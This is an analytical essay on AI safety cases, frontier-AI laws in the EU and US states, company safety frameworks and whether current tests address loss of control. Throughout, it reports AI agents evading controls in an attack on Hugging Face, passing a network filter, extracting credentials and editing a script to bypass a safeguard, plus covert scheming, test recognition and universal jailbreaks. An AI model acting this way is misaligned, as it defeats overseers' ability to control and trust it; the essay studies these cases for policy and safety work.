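The simplest safety argument is that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but this argument stops working as models improve. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) explores what might replace it. The sketches assume that the developer can no longer rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, perhaps by helping with weapons or cyberattacks. They also assume that the model might be able to deliberately do badly in tests or undermine the systems that monitor it. A low test score would then be only weak evidence that the model is incapable.

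The other three arguments also have problems. An argument from control requires evidence that the safeguards would work even if the model were trying to defeat them. An argument from trust is hard to support with tests, since a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. An argument that relies on AI advisers still requires someone to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

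*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that work of this kind uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify releasing a finished model. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. The paper also criticises a template from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which evidence directly supports a claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

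A safety case now needs to start before release, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents being evaluated inside a developer's own systems. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment decisions, which was a reasonable starting point in 2024, and noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection, that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. They agree that a bad one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what a company has already decided to do. Greenblatt's warning applies whenever the people writing the case know the release date is already fixed.

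### Taking one case apart

Feakins and colleagues outline an example of the case they want. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe in the setting where people use it. Below this are claims that developers have "sufficiently controlled" two dangers during development, at deployment and afterwards. The first danger is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

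For weapons, the evidence includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse requests, checking who its users are and monitoring its answers. For deception, it includes training the model to report its reasoning faithfully, looking inside the network for signs that it recognises when it is being tested, and monitoring it with another model. The outline uses "X%" wherever a developer would insert a result.

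One of these results already exists. Feakins and colleagues cite the anti-scheming training that Schoen and colleagues studied, which cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 by about 97%. However, this doesn't show whether the danger is "sufficiently controlled", because the outline doesn't state how much deception would be acceptable. Another objection is that the model may have recognised some of the tests.

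The step from the two dangers to the main claim is weaker still. The outline's list of dangers is explicitly incomplete. The argument depends on confidence that the final list will be complete, but the outline includes no evidence that could justify that confidence. For example, a coup by a few people with perfectly obedient AI would fit neither danger. This gap is forgivable in an illustration, but a company that made the same argument about a real AGI would have shown only that it had dealt with the dangers it thought of.

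Using words instead of a number is a smaller fault. Feakins and colleagues defend qualitative judgements because many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for frontier AI. A developer with no sound basis for a number is right not to invent one, but it should then state what evidence would show that a danger was not sufficiently controlled, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

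*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a more modest example of a case, for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case separates harm the agent could do through the code in RobotCorp's products from other harm it could do, and it records what each step depends on and what could defeat it. RobotCorp only has to decide whether to pay for more work on the project. The claim is therefore that the company could make a case for deployment later, if it builds the planned controls and the evidence turns out well enough, not that the agent is safe. A case written this early can still change the design, as Feakins and colleagues want.

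### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity and makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

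The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environments. They would track how often models recognise a test, and set levels at which training must stop. The programs that grade a model's work would not have access to the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it from monitors. Developers would also keep records that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

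These are sensible controls, and several deal directly with what went wrong in July. A safety case would also need an argument that they are enough, and critics with the time and access to attack that argument. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover the use of finished models inside the company or by the public. Mowshowitz doubts whether the plan would be enough but thinks that, fully implemented, it would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today".

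By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process, and a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both are part of OpenAI's own organisation. Critical industries require the people who verify a system to be more independent of its developers the more dangerous the system is.

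OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the idea to every developer, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article from 1 December. Each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. To pass the first level, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce this.

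The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Much of recent models' capability comes from such reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without reaching a limit based on perplexity alone, which makes the proposal's other evaluations essential.

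### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a family of methods that would rely much more on mathematical proof. Each method has three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification. At a chemical plant, the world model might be a set of equations for heat and pressure, and the specification might set a maximum pressure. The verifier would approve a plan for running the plant only if it could prove that the pressure would stay below the maximum in every situation the equations allow.

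A proof is attractive because it covers every case in the model, while tests cover only a sample. Bloomfield and Rushby find most AI safety frameworks weak but count this proposal as an exception. They point out, however, that it covers only three of their eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It doesn't explicitly cover hazard analysis, the check on the safety requirements or the overall case. The 737 MAX would have passed verification if nobody had included the case of a single faulty sensor in the model. In their main report, Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

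Feakins and colleagues doubt that mathematical proof can work for large, general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical it is even for much simpler software. This is a serious problem for proving that a whole network is safe. It matters less if the verifier checks each proposed action, as a guard does, because a plan to open three valves is far simpler than the network that produced it.

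The world model is the harder part of ruling out a takeover, because it would have to predict how people, companies and governments respond to everything an AGI does. Nobody knows how to build such a model. Guaranteed safe AI could therefore help protect power stations and chemical plants, including from hostile AI, well before it could show that a general assistant is safe.

### Resilience

Engineers also plan for failure. When a train's equipment fails, the train should stop, and the operator can then repair it. If the train crashes instead, the railway can still recover by treating the injured, clearing the line and improving the signals. Bloomfield and Rushby make resilience a major part of their approach to general-purpose AI because they think society will be able to repair many of its harms. They consider resilience "not directly applicable" where the harm would be existential or irreversible.

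Resilience can still help indirectly by providing early warning. In commercial aviation, people must report incidents promptly, and regulators order repairs before the same fault can contribute to a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

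Such a system needs near misses that engineers can learn from, and defence in depth helps to provide them. When one layer fails and another holds, engineers learn about a fault that they might have discovered only through a disaster if there had been a single layer. OpenAI's live monitoring and unalterable records could serve the same purpose if someone investigates the alarms.

Developers can also make their own decisions easier to reverse. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it within hours. If it lets the public download the model, it can't get the copies back, so it needs much stronger assurance first.

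## What do laws and company policies require today?

Laws in the European Union and the United States mostly require developers of frontier AI models to write a safety plan, follow it and report what goes wrong. The developers decide how much risk is too much. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before the public can use it, as a regulator must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers.

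### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes the most demanding duties, which apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This currently means models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

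A group of independent experts, including Bengio, wrote a code of practice that sets out steps for meeting the Act's duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, they call the code a voluntary tool, so developers may comply with the Act in other ways. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

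*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It mentions deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources, which is close to Carlsmith's route to takeover. The code's four risks don't include a coup by people with obedient AI, or gradual disempowerment. But developers must also look for other risks to public safety and fundamental rights, so they could add both of these.

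Under the code, a developer first decides what would make each risk acceptable, usually by choosing levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. One such level might be a model's ability to copy itself onto outside servers without help. The developer then assesses its model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and it may go ahead only when it finds every risk acceptable. It records its reasoning in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office.

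This resembles the demand for heavy assurance, because an unacceptable risk blocks the release. But the code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. One company could accept a 1-in-100 chance of losing control of its model while another accepted no more than one in a million, and each would judge for itself whether it had met its own standard.

The authorities can now challenge that judgement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A separate law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on time.

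So far the European Commission has mostly asked developers for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). With so few people, it will probably have to accept much of what developers report without checking it.

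### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An analysis for the California Assembly explains that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

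- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore covers loss of control only if it could cause harm on that scale. It would cover a model that might kill 60 people while escaping from its developer, but not one that might permanently and peacefully take over a government, unless the takeover also did $1 billion of damage. Gradual disempowerment would not be covered either, because it does not happen in a single incident.

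SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces the risk of such an incident, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. HSE, by contrast, sets a limit on how often industrial accidents that kill 50 people may happen.

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill, send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

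That also gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to stop training if its model deceives the people supervising it, then continues when this happens. It has broken the law, while a rival that trains an equally deceptive model without having made the promise has not.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, brought the act closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now define catastrophic risk identically and require the same safety frameworks. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, and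 a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to an overview by the technology supplier Carahsoft. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

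Outside audits are progress, because an auditor may discover that a company tests its models less often than it claims. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a company could pass even if its framework is too weak.

The laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Developers have 15 days to do so in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York, such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. California's definition is essentially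 the same.

Even the attack on Hugging Face might not meet this definition. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from it, so it would have to qualify under the deception clause. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but they did so during a test of their hacking skills, and lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. A law meant to provide early warning should clearly cover such an obvious warning sign.

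California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. Bonta wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and take any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could be stricter than anything in SB 53, but it would come after an attack, and nobody could sue after an existential catastrophe.

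### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards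 for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees to review compliance by the same date.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. One planned control relates closely to the fear of losing control of AI. Under it, companies are to make sure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The accord isn't binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed but won't be fined.

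| Rule | Harm it covers | What developers must provide, and to whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Systemic risk, including loss of control | Model Report to the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restricted access |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, including through loss of control | Framework to the public; risk summaries and incident reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
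| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Framework to the public; incident reports to a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Framework and yearly audit summary to the public; incident reports to the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | No stated threshold | Internal controls, which an auditor and a board committee review | None |

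### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the companies, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill that would change this. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. But officials use these checks mainly to control content, and the checks were not designed to stop an AI takeover. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, addresses loss of human control, but it is not legally binding.

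### What the companies have promised

American state laws make developers' own frameworks legally binding, so their wording matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds of the kind Koessler and colleagues recommend.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a much higher threshold than California's 50 casualties. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. The framework also lists self-replication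 and the undermining of safeguards as research topics, but does not define the same levels for them.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the top level for cyberattacks. It released the model two days later but restricted its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group. Reaching the top level therefore triggers safeguards but doesn't prohibit release, and OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough.

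Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026 and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a November statement in which a group that included prominent AI safety researchers accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic published the new policy, so "quietly" is unfair, but the pledge is weaker.

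A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced AI. But the same argument would allow every company to continue, because each can point to the others. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In aviation, a manufacturer may not skip a safety test because a competitor did, and enforcing such rules is a large part of a regulator's job.

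The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most explicit of the three about loss of control. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, and also models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public.

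None of the three frameworks includes a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is as open to interpretation as xAI's "non-trivial risk". Without a number or some other agreed standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company's decision to release a model complied with its policy.

### When the companies judged their safeguards too weak

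OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. According to *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted its external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

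OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company committed to pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

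These decisions are evidence that company policies can change what companies do. OpenAI gave up a planned release of its flagship product, though no law required it to. However, several of the pauses came only after incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It may well have fixed the problem, but no outside authority had to confirm the fix.

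Evaluators embedded in AI companies could give outsiders a better view of them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In mid-November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described OpenAI's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

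An evaluator inside the company can examine a model during training, which is when OpenAI's agents have caused much of the trouble. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the evaluator may inspect and publish, and on whether the company has to respond to the findings. Evaluators also need companies to keep inviting them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

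A joint slowdown would remove AI companies' fear of falling behind, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals and may hinder one. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, treat this problem as serious enough to need legal advice. The companies would not need such an agreement if a government imposed the same limits on all of them.

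### Publishing a plan or getting a licence

A disclosure law requires a developer to disclose its plan and follow it, while a licensing law requires an operator to get permission before running the system. In Britain, for example, a company needs a licence before it builds a nuclear plant, and the regulator can stop the project at several later stages, such as before fuel arrives, until it accepts the safety case. The American laws above contain no comparable requirement for approval.

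The difference between nuclear licensing and SB 53 matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe. A nuclear plant stays shut until its operator has made a convincing case for its safety, whereas SB 53 lets an AI developer publish an honest account of its uncertainty and release the model anyway. Anyone who accepts that the developer has the burden of proof should find this inadequate for a system that might end society, even if the developer complies fully.

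California may soon move partway towards licensing. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Independent organisations would test models throughout training and deployment, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts behind the proposals also want the state to consider choosing which auditor evaluates each developer. That would ease the pressure Saurous described, because auditors would no longer depend on developers for their next job.

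The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This power would be useful in an emergency, but it puts the burden of proof back on the state and could come too late for a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. The proposals have no legal force yet. Newsom wants legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on them from January.

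Three bills are also before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

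Hashim and colleagues add that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 fits that description. If they are right, American developers already face something like licensing, but without a published standard. Without one, a company can't prepare its model for review, and the public can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

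Licensing also has limits, because a licence is only as reliable as the hazard analysis behind it. Regulators approved the 737 MAX on the basis of a flawed analysis. If an AI regulator demanded proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate, it could not currently approve any advanced system. If it accepted the evidence that companies now produce, licensing would mainly change who makes the decision. A more practical scheme would grant permission in stages, as nuclear regulators do, with separate decisions on training, internal use and release.

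A federal licensing law will be hard to pass. It would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could then veto it. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After November's elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members, so for an override they would need at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 House Republicans.

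If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release about seven more flagship models in that time.

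## Do the tests in use address the threat?

Critics of AI testing make three complaints that people often run together:

- The methods are too weak for the danger.
- The tests measure the wrong things, such as bias and factual errors.
- Existential risk takes attention from harms that AI already does, perhaps because this suits the companies.

Critics who complain that tests concentrate on bias and factual errors usually want more testing for loss of control. Others call existential risk a distraction and want more work on bias and factual errors. Both groups can be right only if testers neglect loss of control while politicians neglect bias and factual errors.

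Bloomfield and Rushby think the methods are too weak, but they want more attention to everyday failures, which they consider more urgent than existential threats. These views are compatible, because a method that can't show that an AI system won't end society may also fail to show that the system's medical advice is safe.

### Red-teaming and guardrails

In their main report, Bloomfield and Rushby accept red-teaming for initial exploration but call it "woefully incommensurate" with the claimed seriousness of existential risk. Assurance for the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing the system, and they expect an effort on that scale where people claim even higher stakes. As an example of current performance, they cite a Cisco evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 had the lowest failure rate, at 26%, and DeepSeek's R1 failed every test.

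Suppose society wanted at most one in a million attempts to misuse a model to cause a disaster. If the guardrail lets 26% of attempts through, the other obstacles have to stop all but about 1 in 260,000 of those. The attacker can also try again. If ten independent attempts each have a 26% chance of getting through the guardrail, the chance that at least one does is 95%.

A failed test is still much less serious than a plane crash. Red teams choose the requests most likely to get through, and a criminal who obtains a dangerous answer also needs materials, skill and time. The 26% shows how little a safety case could rely on that guardrail, but for these reasons it isn't an estimate of how often a model causes a disaster.

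Guardrails have improved since then. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time its red team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. In February 2026 it described an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

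Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes a safe can withstand a skilled burglar with tools. The rating is useful because an alarm can bring the police before the time is up. Likewise, a guardrail that withstands attack for several hours is much more useful if the company watches for attacks and can close the attacker's account.

OpenAI's own tests give a failure rate for a newer model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity three or higher across 54,218 tasks in one simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, received 73 such flags. In one case Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to bypass a safeguard. The table compares these results with the rates that critical systems need.

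| Event or limit | Rate |
|---|---|
| o1 fails a test of its safeguards | 26 in 100 |
| o3 acts covertly after anti-scheming training | 1 in 250 |
| GPT-6 Astra gets a serious flag in OpenAI's simulation | 1 in 1,600 tasks |
| Limit that "modest" assurance could support | 1 in a million |
| Limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft | 1 in a billion hours |

The rows measure different things and can be compared only roughly, but Astra's rate is close to the one in a thousand that Bloomfield and Rushby's weakest level of assurance could support. A company that ran a million such tasks a day could expect more than 600 serious flags daily. None of the reported cases came close to a catastrophe, but they show that a leading model is far from the reliability of critical systems.

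Bloomfield and Rushby's deeper objection is that a guardrail inside a model shares the model's faults. If a model takes a request for a poison recipe to be a chemistry question, a guardrail that relies on the same understanding will make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guardrails can help, but say nobody can assure that they will. They also worry that as models improve, companies will come to trust them and may carelessly remove the external checks that would have caught their rarer mistakes.

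*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence both for and against this view. It tested 22 models with and without five kinds of jailbreak. Meta's Llama models seemed safe when testers asked directly for harmful content, but their failure rate rose at least several-fold under attack. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks well, and some failed less often under attack than without it. The guardrails inside models can therefore differ widely in quality, although a model that resists these five kinds of jailbreak may still fail against another.

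Companies also use separate classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. These come closer to the external guards that Bloomfield and Rushby want, but a classifier that is itself an AI model can make mistakes nobody predicted.

### What public benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report cover the risks in the EU's code of practice. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks on general knowledge, reasoning, common sense, bias and truthfulness. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions across the six benchmarks.

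Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with the abilities and tendencies each one tests. Three AI models then labelled the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so it labelled the whole collection. The code doesn't specify which abilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so Prandi and colleagues matched them. A question could count towards more than one risk.

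| Risk in the EU's code | Relevant questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even the 0.4% figure overstates how much the tests cover loss of control. Of the 844 questions counted under that heading, 813 are included because they concern misalignment with human values. Most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model can pass an exam about honesty without being honest. The other 31 concern autonomy, power-seeking and a model's reasoning about itself. None of the 194,955 questions tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

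The 88.2% for manipulation is also misleading, because it includes more than 100,000 questions that count as tests of hallucination, often only because a model could get a fact wrong. Only 642 questions, about 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The benchmarks therefore neglect much of manipulation as well as the code's other risks.

This supports the complaint that the tests measure the wrong things, but only for public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left SecureBio, a test of biological risk, out of their six benchmarks, although they found that both OpenAI and Anthropic use it. They also left out confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort, since watching an agent work on a difficult task for a day may reveal more about its autonomy than 10,000 multiple-choice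 questions.

Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential tests don't let the public hold companies to account. That is a fair point, because outsiders can't tell whether a confidential test was hard or whether the company ignored the result. But it doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

Researchers have also built tests for some of the missing abilities. In spring 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which looks for signs that a model could replicate itself. In 2026, AISI added a benchmark for escaping a sandbox (the closed environment in which testers run an agent) and tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

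ForesightSafety Bench, which comes mainly from research institutes in Beijing, is broader, covering 94 kinds of risk in 20 groups, including loss of human control and self-replication. Nearly all the models tested did well on basic content safety, such as refusing to produce hateful material, and on risks in particular industries. They did much worse on autonomous action, dangerous science, robotics, social manipulation and existential risks. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had longer to train against the familiar dangers, and that models often learn to avoid suspicious words without understanding the harm behind them.

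If they are right, adding questions about loss of control won't be enough, because developers could train their models to give the right answers to those too, just as a driver can memorise the answers for a theory test. Coming first among the benchmark's 18 models also doesn't mean a model is safe enough. But the result still undermines any claim that a model that refuses harmful requests must also be safe as an autonomous agent.

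### Harder tests by governments

AISI's tests of hacking ability are much more demanding than a questionnaire. AISI uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and was the second model to complete it.

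AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A successful GPT-6.2 run typically cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

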